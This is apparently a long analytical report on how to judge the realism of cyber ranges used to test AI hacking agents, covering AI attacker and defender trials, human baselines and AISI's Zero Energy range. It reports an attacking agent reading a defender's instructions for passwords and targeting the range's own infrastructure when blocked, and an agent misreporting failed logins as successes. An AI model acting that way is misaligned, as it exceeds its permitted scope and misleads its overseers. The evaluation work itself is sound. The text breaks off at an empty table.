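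The product has an automatic part that restricts accounts on its own, and the AI agents in the study had no control over it. After the agents began choosing rules, the product logged about 4,760 blocks, and only 51 of them came from rules the agents had chosen. The share from the agents' rules varied from 0% to 71% between trials. A tester who credited the agents' choices when an attack failed would usually have been wrong.

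When an attacking agent fails on a range, a reviewer may see a dead end in its log, but the cause may be one automatic decision about one account. In this study, the automatic part restricted essentially only the account from which NodeZero started moving through the network, and left alone the others it used. Prinos and Brush suspect that a different starting account might have changed the results. Testers who give every agent the same account may therefore be measuring how the product treats that account.

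The product also behaved differently over the nine days, although nobody had changed its settings. On 18 May, in an attack before any agent had chosen rules, the automatic part blocked 111 actions. Two days later, in the same test on the same network, it blocked 991. Prinos and Brush present this as the product's own evolution, but old alerts may account for some of it, because the two had not yet begun to clear them fully between attacks. After they did, the count before any rule changes fell to 2 in one pair of trials and 71 in another. A later attack in the second pair still brought 924 blocks, so clearing the alerts did not make the product's behavior consistent.

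Leftover alerts had already spoiled some early trials. The product had marked machines as high-risk because of earlier attacks, and it shut down new attacks so quickly that several runs in a row produced almost no results. If the testers had been comparing AI attackers, the last one tested would have looked incompetent.

The opposite can happen on a range without defences. *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026), a report from the research organisation RAND, describes an AI model that took advantage of the progress another model had made on the same target. An operator should ask how testers reset a range between runs, and whether the reset clears the data the security product has stored. The product in Prinos and Brush's study kept part of that data in Microsoft's cloud, where resetting the machines did not clear it.

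They also switched off the product's cloud-based protection, because Microsoft updates it continually and they could not have kept it constant. So although this range ran a real commercial product, it was less well defended than a company that left that protection on, and its results still weren't repeatable.

### AI agents as defenders

*Dynamic Cyber Ranges* describes the most direct attempt to put responders on a range without paying people. Its authors work at Alias Robotics, a Spanish company that develops AI security software, at the range provider CYBER RANGES, or at the University of Naples. One agent attacks, knowing only where to start, while other agents defend with a map of the network, administrator passwords and access to the monitoring systems. Claude Opus 4.6 was the attacker in every contest. The defenders used either the same model or alias2-mini, a smaller one that a company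 can run on its own machines.

The researchers first used two of the *MHBench* networks and gave the attacker an hour to collect as many targets as it could. They compared one defender on a single important host, a separate defender on every host, and one defender with control of the whole network.

| Defence | Targets taken, 6 hosts | Targets taken, 30 hosts |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6 of 6 | 20 of 30 |
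| One defender on one host | 4 of 6 | 18 to 21 of 30 |
| One defender on every host | 0 of 6 | 0 of 30 |
| One defender controlling all hosts | 0 of 6 | 0 of 30 |

The paper's introduction summarises this as a fall in the attacker's success from 100% to 0% on both networks, but the table shows a fall from 67% on the larger one. Alias Robotics' press release *Operating cyber defense at AI speed* (2026) repeats "from 100% to 0%" without naming the networks, next to a description of the company's own product. Both companies gain if customers believe that undefended ranges are obsolete and that AI defenders work.

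The zeros are less impressive given how the defenders got them. On the larger network, they blocked all incoming traffic on every machine before the attacker had established itself. This stopped the attack, but it also made every server unreachable. No customers or employees used the simulated network, so the outage had no consequences for the defenders.

Defenders at a company have to keep it running while they fight off attackers. According to Computer Weekly's *Sans Institute preps live systems for Nato cyber exercise*, teams in Nato's 2026 Locked Shields exercise had to protect a working power-generation system under attack, and success included uninterrupted generation as well as stopping the attackers. Builders of ranges for AI agents could do something similar with a simple program that opens the simulated firm's website and saves a file on its server every minute, counting each failure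 against the defenders.

The defenders were also faster than the attacker. Without opposition, the attacker needed 29 minutes to take its first target on the smaller network and 22 on the larger one. The defenders secured the hosts within 15 minutes, and often within 5, because they already knew the network and the attacker still had to explore it. Real companies also know their own networks, but they have usually left weaknesses unfixed for years, so a team that fixes everything in the first 15 minutes is not typical.

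The researchers then tested two professional ranges, which had fewer hosts than the larger *MHBench* network but were more complex. They started the defenders 30 minutes before the attacker. On the first range, which imitates a technology company with about 20 hosts, the undefended attacker took over 11 of the 13 hosts it discovered in about 4 hours. When Opus 4.6 defended the network, the attacker took over 6 hosts in 12 hours but still gained control of the domain. The defender had changed passwords across the domain but left a factory password on the monitoring system, whose logs contained the new passwords.

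The paper reports this as a 45% reduction in hosts taken, comparing the defended run with whichever of the two undefended runs was more successful for the attacker. In the other undefended run, the attacker also took 6 hosts, but some workstations had crashed and it could not finish. With only one defended run and two very different undefended ones, the tripling of the time is better evidence that the defender helped than the number of hosts, though neither is strong evidence.

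When alias2-mini defended the same network, it noticed the attacker in about 20 minutes, compared with about 2 hours for Opus 4.6. It then changed no passwords, left the monitoring system on its factory settings, and in the fourth hour locked itself out of its own machine. The attacker took 11 hosts, the same number as when nobody was defending. Because alias2-mini responded poorly, detecting the attack sooner did not reduce the number of hosts lost, so testers who judge a range's defenders by how quickly they raise an alarm may pick the wrong ones.

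The other professional range imitates a healthcare provider and a government agency. With no defender, the attacker needed about 48 hours over several sessions to take over both. With Opus 4.6 defending, the attacker took no hosts in almost 7 hours. Opus detected the attacker after 32 minutes and contained it 16 minutes later, and the defender's logs show that it blocked the attacker. With alias2-mini defending, the attacker also took no hosts, in a little over 4½ hours. But alias2-mini had put its firewall rules on its own machine and was watching the wrong part of the network. Strong passwords and other protections that the builders had put in the range seem to have stopped the attacker.

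The two defenders got the same score, but only one of them took any defensive action. Luck may have helped the other, as well as the network's existing protections, because an attacker took 3 hosts despite those protections in an undefended session of about 4 hours. An operator has to read what the defenders did to know whether a range has real opposition, because an attack can fail for other reasons.

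The researchers acknowledge that these tests probably exaggerate how well the defenders detect attacks, because the attacking model made thousands of noisy attempts to guess passwords despite being told to be discreet. It isn't clear whether the model was unable to be discreet or just wasn't discreet on these ranges.

Adding defenders also introduced a new artefact of the simulation. In one early experiment, the attacker and the defender shared a machine, and the attacker read the defender's instructions, which contained the administrator passwords. When defenders blocked the attacker, it sometimes targeted the systems that ran the range. The researchers moved the two agents to separate machines and told the attacker what was out of bounds. A company's security team doesn't keep its instructions where an intruder can read them, so a reviewer should check where the defending agent runs and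 what it stores there.

### The case for leaving defenders out

Defenders make a range more realistic, but a tester could reasonably do without them. Human defenders learn, so the tenth agent faces a better team than the first, which makes runs harder to compare. They are also expensive. Ten runs as long as GPT-6.2 Astra's median run on Zero Energy would last about 154 hours, so two analysts on duty throughout would work 308 hours in total. With runs as long as GPT-6 Astra's, they would work about 850 hours.

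Failures can also be easier to interpret on an undefended range, because the agent must have lacked the skill, or at least the time, to go on. On a defended range, testers may not know whether it lacked the skill or the defenders stopped it. Testers could measure hacking ability without defenders, measure the ability to stay unnoticed in a separate test, and combine the results.

Combining the separate results can be misleading because an agent behaves differently when it knows someone is watching. Suppose an agent on an undefended range succeeds in 60% of runs and takes 200 conspicuous actions in each. If defenders notice each such action with probability p = 0.02, the estimated chance of succeeding unnoticed is about 1% (0.6 × 0.018). But if the agent knew about the defenders, it might choose a more difficult route with only 50 such actions and succeed in 40% of runs. Its chance of succeeding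 unnoticed would then be about 15% (0.4 × 0.36). The undefended test can't show this because the agent had no reason to look for the other route.

The objection about comparability is a good one, but leaving out human defenders doesn't fully answer it, as the endpoint product's jump from 111 to 991 blocks shows. AI defenders at least keep no memory between runs if testers reset them properly. Their behavior still varies from run to run, so testers need more runs. In the MHBench tests, a defender controlling all the hosts cost about $1 to $6 for a one-hour session, which is cheap compared with two analysts.

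Undefended ranges are also becoming too easy. Sperisen and colleagues gave Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, puzzles that most participants in an earlier RAND study had failed to solve in eight hours with the help of 2025 chatbots. It solved each puzzle in under an hour, for less than $20 in total. They conclude that tests must go beyond puzzles and passive targets and include defenders who can detect and counter an attack. They concede that such tests cost more, are more complex, and depend on how skilled the defenders are. They did not run one themselves, so this is a judgment based mainly on how easy the puzzles had become.

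AISI reached the same view in April, writing that it would soon be unable to tell the most capable models apart in environments without defences. It planned ranges with active monitoring, endpoint detection and real-time incident response, and by December it had partly carried out that plan. Help Net Security reports that Zero Energy ran automatic endpoint protection but had no person or agent to respond.

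A tester with a limited budget could start every agent on the undefended range, which is cheap to run and makes it easy to compare models. Only agents that finish it would go on to the defended range, since those that fail are unlikely to succeed against a security team. The defended runs would have to be long enough for a patient attacker, and the defenders good enough that beating them is evidence of an agent's skill. Someone who has faced real security teams is well placed to judge both.

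## Testing the reviewers' judgment: human runs, live networks and disagreement

An operator who has broken into dozens of companies can still misjudge a range. AISI predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve Zero Energy, one of its own ranges, but two models solved it, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. That prediction was about difficulty, and the results showed it was wrong. An opinion about realism is harder to check because no single result can contradict it.

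There seems to be no published study that checked professionals' ratings of a cyber range's realism. Testers can still check an operator's opinion indirectly by watching people attempt the range, reading the agents' logs, comparing the results with work on a live network, and asking a second operator.

### Timing people on the range

AISI's figure of 20 hours for The Last Ones is an estimate. Someone who knows a network can make such an estimate by adding up how long each step should take an expert. This is quick, but a person who knows the right route is likely to leave out the time spent on wrong ones. If each of 32 steps takes 37.5 minutes, the total is 20 hours. If the expert also follows ten false leads for an hour each, it is 30. A builder's estimate is therefore probably too low, and the more believable clutter the range contains, the larger the error will be.

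A measured time comes from people who attempt the range without knowing the solution. Testers have to decide how to count those who don't finish. Suppose five experts get 20 hours each, and three of them finish, in 11, 14 and 18 hours. Those three average about 14 hours, but this leaves out the two slowest people. The median for all five is 18 hours, however long the other two would have needed.

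A few experts can give only a rough figure. If testers choose n experts at random, the chance that the true median for all such experts lies between the fastest and slowest times is

1 − 2 × (1/2)ⁿ,

because it lies outside only if every expert happens to be faster than the median or every expert happens to be slower. For three experts this is 75%, and for five it is about 94%. But the gap between the fastest and slowest may be very wide, and testers rarely choose at random, since they hire whoever is available and willing.

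Completion rates are just as uncertain. If three out of three experts finish the range, the 95% Wilson interval for the share of experts who could finish it runs from about 44% to 100%. One success is enough to show that a person can solve the range, which is useful to know when its builders didn't plant an attack path.

Competitions provide much larger baselines. Help Net Security's *HTB AI Range benchmarks the safety and limits of autonomous security agents* (2025) reports on a contest that Hack The Box held in April 2025. AI teams solved 19 of the 20 easiest challenges, which were one-step problems, and did about as well on them as 403 human teams. People did far better on the final challenges, which took several steps. The models date from 2025 and the tasks were puzzles, so the result is weak evidence about networks today. But with 403 teams, the organisers could tell an unusually good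 team from an ordinary one.

Even a precise baseline doesn't show that a range is realistic, because experts might need exactly 20 hours to get through a network unlike any company's. It would be more informative to compare experienced operators with puzzle players of equal technical skill. If the operators do no better, knowing how companies work probably gives no advantage in the range. Testers can also ask operators during a run what they expect to find next. Repeated wrong guesses may be a sign that the network's builders had never worked in an office like the one they simulated.

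### What professionals noticed on a simulated network

The largest experiment with professionals on a range was about decoys. *The Tularosa Study* (Ferguson-Walter, Shade and colleagues, 2019) describes how 132 professional red-teamers, each working alone, attacked separate copies of a simulated company network with 25 Windows and 25 Linux machines. To make the network look lived-in, the builders created 130 user accounts and had staff use some of them to fill the logs. Fifteen of the accounts, about one in nine, were domain administrators, a share an operator would probably find high.

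Some participants' networks also contained 50 decoys. These answered scans almost exactly as real machines would, but every attempt to log in or break in failed. Some participants received a warning that the network might contain deception, whether or not it did. All participants knew beforehand that the network was simulated.

After the first day, the researchers scored how strongly each participant believed there was deception, from 1 (definitely none) to 5 (definitely some). The average was 3.60 among people whose network had decoys and 2.19 among the others. The difference between people who had been warned (3.21) and those who hadn't (2.58) was smaller and could be chance. Judging by the published statistics, this analysis covered only about 65 people.

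So the participants' general suspicions had some basis, but the participants were much worse at saying which machines were fake. Ferguson-Walter, Major and colleagues (2021), in *Examining the Efficacy of Decoy-based and Psychological Cyber Deception*, analysed data from 123 of the participants, 60 of whom had decoys on their network. Only one of the 60 correctly identified any decoys, and that person also mistook several real machines for fakes. Another participant complained that the network was "filled with deception" when it had none.

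In earlier pilot studies, participants who ran into trouble questioned their tools, their skills and themselves before questioning the network. Professionals may not be looking for fakes. *Cyber expert feedback* (2023), a questionnaire study by several of the same researchers, found that experts were unlikely to expect deception.

Identifying decoys in a single day is a different task from reviewing a range, and the researchers never asked participants how realistic the network was. In the closest question, participants rated the tools they had received, at an average of 3.51 out of 5. Still, the results are a reason to doubt that an operator will notice a range's artefacts just by attacking it. An operator could first attack the range without seeing its plans and record an overall impression. The testers could then hand over the network diagram and the list of planted weaknesses so that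 the operator can look for specific faults.

### Reading the agents' logs

An agent gets the same score whether it reaches the goal through a range artefact or a plausible weakness, so somebody has to read what it did. On Zero Energy, the setup error that gave the models too much access was in the range's router. Help Net Security reports that a model could make its connections appear to come from inside the network, and so reach protected servers and domain controllers without first taking over the outward-facing machines.

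Real companies misconfigure routers too, so a reviewer can't dismiss a route just because nobody planned it. Asking whose equipment was at fault is more useful. If the simulated company's administrator could have made the mistake, the route is fair, and perhaps more realistic than anything the builders planted. If the fault lies in equipment that exists only to run the test, no real intruder would find it. The router on Zero Energy falls between these cases, because a company also has a router at its boundary, but this one had to separate a test machine from the company it was attacking. Mathur reports that AISI plans to strengthen the network's isolation in the next version.

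A reviewer can start by comparing the order in which an agent reached each host with the network diagram. An agent that gets to a protected server without touching anything in front of it has either found a clever route or used a shortcut. Contact with the test's own equipment is another sign of a shortcut. The Tularosa network, for example, had a time server that synchronized the researchers' records, and the researchers told participants to leave it alone because an attack on it could have ruined the data.

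Reviewers also need to read failed runs, because an agent may have stopped when a virtual machine crashed or when the tester's software cut it off. They can't rely on the agent's own account of what happened. ARTEMIS, the agent system that Lin and colleagues built, reported successful logins with factory passwords when the server had rejected them. The server had sent the agent back to the login page, but its reply contained a code that normally means success.

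The Tularosa experiment produced more than 1,600 gigabytes of data, and Ferguson-Walter and colleagues wrote that having experts label it all could have taken as much work as the experiment itself. They also found that no single record was complete, because keystroke logs miss what a person does with a mouse and network traffic records don't show what happens inside an encrypted connection.

If agents take a shortcut in a quarter of runs, a reviewer who reads three logs will miss it about 42% of the time (0.75³). A reviewer who reads all 12 of GPT-6.2 Astra's runs on Zero Energy would miss it only about 3% of the time (0.75¹²). A program could therefore list the hosts the agent reached in each run, in order, and an operator could read the parts of the logs where the order looks odd.

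### Comparing a range with a live network

Lin and colleagues' test on a university's live network is the best available evidence of how people and agents perform on a network that wasn't built for testing. The researchers gave each of the ten professionals $2,000, an account with a student's rights and a machine running Kali Linux, and asked for at least 10 hours of work. The agents used the same kind of machine, and the researchers counted only the first 10 hours of ARTEMIS's 16-hour runs.

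There was no flag to find, so the researchers had to score whatever people reported. Each valid vulnerability earned points for severity, from 1 for a minor finding to 8 for a critical one, plus points for technical complexity:

complexity = D + E if the person exploited it, or D − 0.2 × E if the person only confirmed that it was there,

where D is how hard the vulnerability was to detect and E is how hard it was to exploit. Suppose a critical vulnerability has D = 4 and E = 5. Someone who exploits it gets 17 points, and someone who stops after confirming it gets 11. A consequence of this rule is that, among people who stop there, those who found something harder to exploit get fewer points.

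The best professional scored 111.4 and the worst 25.4. One version of ARTEMIS, which combined several companies' models, scored 95.2 and came second overall. The other, which ran only on OpenAI's GPT-5, scored 53.2 and beat five of the ten professionals, one of them by 0.2 points. The ranking depends partly on the scoring formula. If only severity had counted, the overall winner would have come fourth, though the better version of ARTEMIS would still have been second.

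These results show that a small baseline can be misleading. If the researchers had hired only three of the ten professionals, chosen at random, there would have been a 1 in 12 chance that all three outscored the GPT-5 version, and the same chance that it outscored all three.

The models are from 2025, and later ones are far stronger, so the ranking matters less now than how poorly other tests predicted it. Lin and colleagues also compared some of the systems on Cybench, a set of capture-the-flag tasks.

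| System | Model | Cybench tasks solved | Score on the live network |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARTEMIS | GPT-5 | 48.6% | 53.2 |
| CyAgent | GPT-5 | 45.9% | 19.4 |
| CyAgent | Claude Sonnet 4 | 35% | 23.6 |

With the same model, ARTEMIS and the simpler CyAgent scored nearly the same on the puzzles, but ARTEMIS scored almost three times as high on the live network. CyAgent did better with GPT-5 on the puzzles and slightly better with Claude Sonnet 4 on the network. Each network score comes from a single run, so the slight difference between models there could easily be luck. The gap between ARTEMIS and CyAgent is large enough to take more seriously, and it suggests that the network required something the puzzles didn't, such as keeping track of many leads over hours.

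The clearest warning for range builders comes from Incalmo, which did well on most of the simulated networks of *MHBench* but got stuck early in reconnaissance on the university's network and found nothing. Lin and colleagues blame the rigid order of its steps. The two results aren't directly comparable, because on the university's network Incalmo ran on a different model and looked for vulnerabilities instead of particular files. Two other systems also found nothing, but because they refused the task, a difference that the scores alone don't show.

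Tests on vulnerabilities that people found and ARTEMIS missed also support the operators' complaints about reconnaissance. Lin and colleagues gave ARTEMIS hints about four of these, ranging from a detailed description to just the name of the host. It found each one at least once. They concluded that its main difficulty was recognising where a weakness might be, and that it could usually carry out the attack once it knew. A simulated network that leads an agent from one weakness to the next would hide that difficulty.

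A test on a live network isn't perfectly realistic either. The university's IT staff knew about the test and approved suspicious actions that they would otherwise have blocked. Ten hours is also short, since most penetration tests last one to two weeks. And nobody can repeat the test, because the university fixed the vulnerabilities that participants found.

Lin and colleagues hope to build copies of such environments that researchers can rerun. The most direct check of realism would then be to run the same agents on the network and on its copy, and see whether the same agents do well and get stuck in the same places. If an agent does much better on the copy, an operator could look for what the builders left out.

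The Tularosa researchers may have seen a difference between live and simulated networks. In the pilot studies, on a working network, merely warning people about deception seemed to affect their attacks. On the simulated network, a warning without decoys had no statistically significant effect on performance. Ferguson-Walter and colleagues acknowledge that the simulated network had no real users and no mess except what they had designed, and the 2021 analysis suggests that this is why the warning had so little effect. People on a real network find plenty of odd things that they can mistake for a trap. This explanation is plausible, but nobody has tested it by adding mess to the simulated network.

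### When two operators disagree

Professionals can come to opposite conclusions about the same network. Among the Tularosa participants who faced decoys without warning, equal numbers described the network as secure and as insecure, although they had all attacked identical copies. The professionals in Lin and colleagues' study also saw different parts of the university's network. Together they found 49 vulnerabilities, but each found about 7 on average. Two operators who review a large range may therefore disagree partly because they looked in different places.

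To measure disagreement, testers can give both operators the same list of features. Suppose the list has 20 features of the ten-host engineering firm, and each operator marks 10 of them as unrealistic.

| | Operator B: unrealistic | Operator B: realistic |
|---|---|---|
| Operator A: unrealistic | 7 | 3 |
| Operator A: realistic | 3 | 7 |

They agree on 14 of the 20, or 70%. This sounds fairly good, but two people who each marked half the features at random would agree 50% of the time. Cohen's kappa, a common measure of agreement, allows for this:

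κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement) = (0.7 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) = 0.4.

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance. Ferguson-Walter and colleagues treat 0.8 as sufficient in their 2021 analysis, and the two operators would have to agree on 18 features to reach it. Two raters who scored the Tularosa participants' belief in deception agreed 83% of the time, with a kappa of 0.77. The same 83% would give the operators a kappa of only 0.66, because they choose between two answers, which makes chance agreement more likely than on the raters' five-point scale.

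Kappa is imprecise when the list of features is short. With 20 features, a kappa of 0.4 has a rough 95% interval from about 0 to 0.8, so the operators' agreement might be barely better than chance or might be good. Kappa can also be low when operators find most of a range realistic, even if they agree on most features. If each operator marks only 2 of the 20 features as unrealistic and only 1 of those is the same, they agree on 18 features but kappa is just 0.44. Testers should publish the table of ratings as well as kappa.

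Written criteria can remove many disagreements, because operators may interpret "unrealistic" differently. Operator A may have marked the silly employee names, the empty mailboxes and the identical creation dates because no company looks like that. Operator B may have left the names unmarked because they don't affect an attack. The testers could define an unrealistic feature as one that a real company of this size would rarely have and that makes an attack easier or harder. Both operators should then leave the names unmarked. If such definitions settle four of the six disagreements and each operator still marks 10 features, kappa rises to 0.8.

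The operators should also write down their first ratings separately. If B sees A's list first, B may go along with it, and high agreement could then reflect A's influence instead of two independent judgments. They can then compare lists and revise their ratings, and the testers can keep both versions. The remaining disagreements may be the most useful part of the review. If A thinks a shared administrator password is too careless to be realistic and B sees one every month, their clients probably differ, and the testers have learned that the range resembles some companies more than others.

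However, two operators can agree and both be wrong. They may make the same mistakes because they trained at the same firm and worked for the same kind of client.

### Scoring difficulty is a different job

Irregular's *Introducing SOLVE+* describes an early version of a system for scoring how hard a whole attack scenario is, meant to make such judgments about a range more consistent. The builders divide the scenario into steps and score each for five skills: finding flaws in software, writing programs that exploit them, gathering information, staying hidden, and deceiving people. A sixth score, for planning, covers the whole scenario.

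For each skill, the builders choose scores from tables of written descriptions. For example, a step scores 0 for breadth of reconnaissance if the attacker receives the exact target, and 8 if the attacker has to search many environments and some leads are misleading. A colleague reviews the scores before anyone uses the scenario. Written descriptions and a second opinion also help two operators agree, but Irregular still calls the scale subjective. A colleague who sees the first scores before giving an opinion may be drawn towards them, as operator B might be.

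The formula for combining the steps gives most weight to the hardest ones. With step scores s₁ to sₙ,

total = planning / 5 + ln(e^s₁ + … + e^sₙ − (n − 1)),

where ln is the natural logarithm and subtracting n − 1 keeps steps with a score of 0 from adding anything. Irregular uses the same kind of sum to combine the skills within a step. As an example, it scored a ten-step imitation of a Russian espionage group's methods. The hardest step, moving to a second machine with stolen credentials, scored 3.4, and the planning score was 4.2. The total was 5.4, which Irregular classes as a medium challenge, suitable for an experienced security researcher.

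Very different scenarios can have the same total. By this formula, 32 steps that score 2 each come to about 5.3 before planning is counted, the same as one step that scores 5.3. An agent might manage one of these scenarios and not the other, so Irregular publishes the score for each step alongside the total.

Neither figure measures realism. Suppose the two weaknesses at the engineering firm, the old installation file and the shared password, each score 2, and the planning score is 1. The total is about 2.8, which counts as easy. If a builder replaces the shared password with an obscure software flaw that scores 9, the total rises to about 9.2. The range is now a challenge for top experts but less like a small engineering firm. A builder could also raise the reconnaissance score by adding misleading documents that no employee would write.

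The scores are also the builders' estimates of what people would find hard, made before any AI system tries the scenario. Like the 20-hour estimate, they need checking against human runs. If the scores are accurate, people should slow down or give up most often at the highest-scoring steps. Irregular suggests reading the scores as a measure of how much a model could help its user, so a model that completes an expert-level step supplies expert-level ability. This follows only if the step is as hard for a person as the builders thought.

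### Where operators' experience misleads them

Operators know the networks of organisations that hired them, and most companies never hire a red team. Red-team exercises partly test detection and response, so clients probably tend to have staff who do this work. Suppose 10% of companies have a security team, and 80% of those hire red teams, compared with 2% of the rest. About 82% of an operator's clients would then have a security team (0.08 / 0.098). The operator might reject a simulated network without a security team as unrealistic, even though 90% of companies in this example have none.

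Incident responders, by contrast, mostly see networks where the defences failed. Testers could ask a red-team operator and an incident responder to review a range, and should ask every reviewer what kinds of organisations they have worked for. A review from someone who has only worked on bank networks is still useful if the range represents a bank.

Some reviewers also sell ranges. SpecterOps, which helped to build AISI's ranges, advertises ranges with "realism and rigor that other platforms cannot match". Its experience is a good reason to hire it as a builder, but it would have an interest in finding its own ranges realistic and its competitors' lacking. For Zero Energy, AISI also had help from the NCSC, which reviewed the security architecture and doesn't compete with range companies. That review would help to establish that the controls were sensible, but not that ordinary companies have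 them.

A seller's opinion of a range is easier to use if it is specific. Another operator can check a claim that the range's file shares contain expired passwords in about the usual proportion, while a general claim that the range is realistic is of little use to a reader.

The hardest bias to correct may be that operators judge difficulty by what is hard for people. An operator who finds a step exhausting will probably expect it to slow down an agent too. In Lin and colleagues' test, one of the best professionals noticed a vulnerable directory server, which others reported, but never went back to it. ARTEMIS started a sub-agent on each promising lead as soon as it found one, with as many as eight working at once, so it had less need to remember leads for later. Builders who add dozens of such leads to a range to wear down the attacker may be testing a limit that agents don't share.

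Operators can misjudge how hard a step is for an agent in either direction. Eight of the ten professionals found a way to run commands on a Windows machine through a remote-control page in a web browser, so an operator would have rated that step as easy. ARTEMIS had trouble with graphical interfaces, so it reported some minor faults in the same product and moved on. Six of the professionals also broke into a server through its modern management page, but none of them broke into an older server with the same weakness, because its encryption was so outdated that their browsers refused to open the page. Both versions of ARTEMIS got in because they worked from the command line, where they could ignore the encryption problem.

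## Turning a review into changes: the Zero Energy range

Builders usually learn which of their guesses about a range's difficulty were wrong only when agents attack it. AISI spent five months building Zero Energy with SpecterOps' help, and NCSC helped review the security architecture, but two models solved the range the first time AISI tested them on it. AISI then published a list of the network's faults and some planned repairs.

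### What the builders put in

Zero Energy imitates a company that does sensitive commercial research. According to Help Net Security, its network has three separate Active Directory forests, one each for ordinary corporate work, systems management, and research and development. An account in one forest normally has no rights in another unless administrators link the two. So an intruder who takes over the corporate forest still has to find a way into the research forest, whereas at the ten-host engineering firm a single domain controller gave access to nearly everything.

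The builders also added controls against the kind of carelessness that ruined the engineering firm. Staff use single sign-on, in which one central service confirms their identity to other systems, so they have fewer passwords to reuse or leave in files. The administrator works from a dedicated workstation, so an intruder who takes over an ordinary laptop shouldn't find the administrator's credentials on it. Internal traffic is signed to make it hard to alter, or encrypted to make it hard to read.

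AISI planted no route to the goal in Zero Energy, so testers have no list of known steps to show how far a failed run got, as they do with the 32 steps of The Last Ones. They could still record which of the forests an agent entered. AISI also couldn't be sure that a solution existed. If every model had failed, the models might have been too weak, or there might have been no way in. The failures of GPT-5.6 Sol, the oldest of the three models, therefore became informative only when the newer ones succeeded.

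The agent had to recover the password hash of the research domain's main administrator account. A password hash is a scrambled form of a password, and an intruder can sometimes use it in place of the password. AISI could mark a run by comparing the agent's answer with the correct hash, as it would in a capture-the-flag task. Unlike a flag, though, such a hash exists in every Windows domain, and a real intruder would want it.

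### The results

| Model | Runs solved | Median time | Median cost | 95% Wilson interval for the success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 | 76% to 100% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 | 74% to 100% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – | – |

So a model with a perfect score could still fail almost one time in four. Similarly, if Sol failed all of, say, 12 attempts, its true success rate could still be as high as 24%.

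Mathur says an unrelated infrastructure problem cut short GPT-6 Astra's twelfth run. Counting that run as a failure would lower the interval to between 65% and 99%. AISI was probably right to leave it out, but a reviewer should check what caused the problem, because an agent can crash a machine by attacking it. Leaving out interrupted runs can also bias a result, since slower runs have more time to be interrupted.

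GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. Both Astra models solved the range every time, but the newer one was almost three times as fast and cost about 40% as much.

Help Net Security reports that the agents drew on protocol analysis, cryptography and knowledge of operating system internals. They formed hypotheses, tested them with experiments, and built or repaired their own tools. AISI hadn't seen this behaviour on its earlier ranges. That may be because the models were new, but a range with a planted path also gives an agent little reason to do research. News' *OpenAIs GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UKs toughest cyber test in just 5 hours* (2026) reports that the researchers said the results supported the view that both models meet OpenAI's "Critical" threshold, which concerns whether a model can devise and carry out new attacks on protected targets without help.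 A test of whether an agent can devise new attacks doesn't need believable employees, so Zero Energy is better evidence for that claim than for one about typical companies.

### Why the forecast failed

TRT Haber, the news channel of Turkey's state broadcaster, reports in *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini beş saatte* that the AISI experts who expected the range to outlast every model released in 2026 had planned to use it for several months. The Romanian news site CursDeGuvernare adds in *2 modele OpenAI au compromis autonom „Zero Energy”* that AISI had kept raising its forecasts of cyber ability throughout the year, but progress still exceeded them.

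The forecast combined a judgment about the network with one about how fast models would improve, and its failure doesn't show which was wrong. The models also attacked an easier network than AISI intended, because the router fault let them reach internal systems from the start. An operator who had called the intended design very hard to break might have been right.

Long attacks also make forecasting difficult because small gains in skill can produce sudden jumps in the success rate. An agent with an 85% chance of completing each step of a 20-step attack finishes about 4% of runs (0.85²⁰), while one with a 99% chance per step finishes about 82% (0.99²⁰). An expert who watched the first agent fail repeatedly might reasonably conclude that the range was years beyond it, although it was already getting most steps right. Sol, a model from July, failed every time, while GPT-6 Astra, released in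 September, solved every run it finished.

The builders may also have relied too much on the fact that nobody had found a way in. The Spanish-language technology site Diario TI, in Diario TI's *GPT-6.2 Astra supera la prueba de ciberataque más difícil del Reino Unido*, says that the NCSC reviewed the design and found no complete route to the goal. This is second-hand, since Diario TI takes it from another outlet's summary. If it is true, it was weaker evidence than it sounds. Suppose the reviewers had thought it 80% likely that some route existed, and that they had a 50% chance of finding a route if there was one. After finding nothing, they should still have thought it about 67% likely that a route existed:

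(0.8 × 0.5) / (0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2) ≈ 0.67.

If they'd had a 90% chance of finding a route, the figure would have fallen to about 29%. A failed search is therefore more reassuring when the search is more thorough, and reading a design is less thorough than attacking the finished network for days.

Operators' working habits may be part of the explanation. A client pays for a few weeks, and the team usually finds an easier way in before it has to do original research on a network protocol. An operator may therefore judge a range close to unbreakable when the standard techniques fail on it. The Astra models kept going after those techniques failed, and GPT-6.2 Astra did so for less than the price of an hour of a consultant's time.

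AISI could learn more from its next forecast by asking its experts to predict separately how long a human team would need and how likely a model is to succeed by a given date. It could check the first prediction by having people attempt the range. If the experts gave the second as a probability, such as 10% by December, AISI could compare forecasts with results across several ranges and see whether its experts are consistently too confident.

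### How the router fault got through

AISI says a mistake in the router's settings let the agents disguise their connections as internal ones, so they began from "a position of assumed compromise", although they had no login credentials.

Diario TI reports that AISI's own review missed the mistake. Even careful reviewers could have missed it. Architecture reviewers check whether the planned network is sound, and in the plan the router presumably blocked those connections. The mistake was in how the router actually worked, so they were unlikely to notice it without testing the finished range.

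Such a test would start from the agents' machine before any agent runs. The tester would list every host shown as unreachable on the diagram and try to contact each one. An ordinary scan might have missed this fault, because the servers may have answered only connections that seemed to come from inside. The tester would also have to try connections disguised as internal ones, which takes someone who expects the range's equipment to be faulty.

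Running an agent before the official test can also expose such faults, but whether this works depends on the agent. Sol failed on the range every time, so if AISI had used it as a trial attacker, AISI could not have found the problem from its final score. Its logs might have shown the problem if it had reached a protected server and got stuck there.

The three models can still be compared if they all attacked the same faulty version. The fault most weakens the claim about breaking into a company from outside, because an agent that starts outside must first take over an outward-facing machine, and the Astra models could skip that step. If GPT-6.2 Astra took over such a machine in half of its attempts and then did as well as before, its success rate would be between 38% and 50%, instead of between 76% and 100%. It might do better, because the captured machine could contain credentials that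 help with the rest of the attack.

### Which faults to fix first

AISI lists many other unrealistic features. In this table, only the changes marked as planned are AISI's own, and the rest are possibilities.

| What was unrealistic | Likely effect on the attacker | Possible change | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
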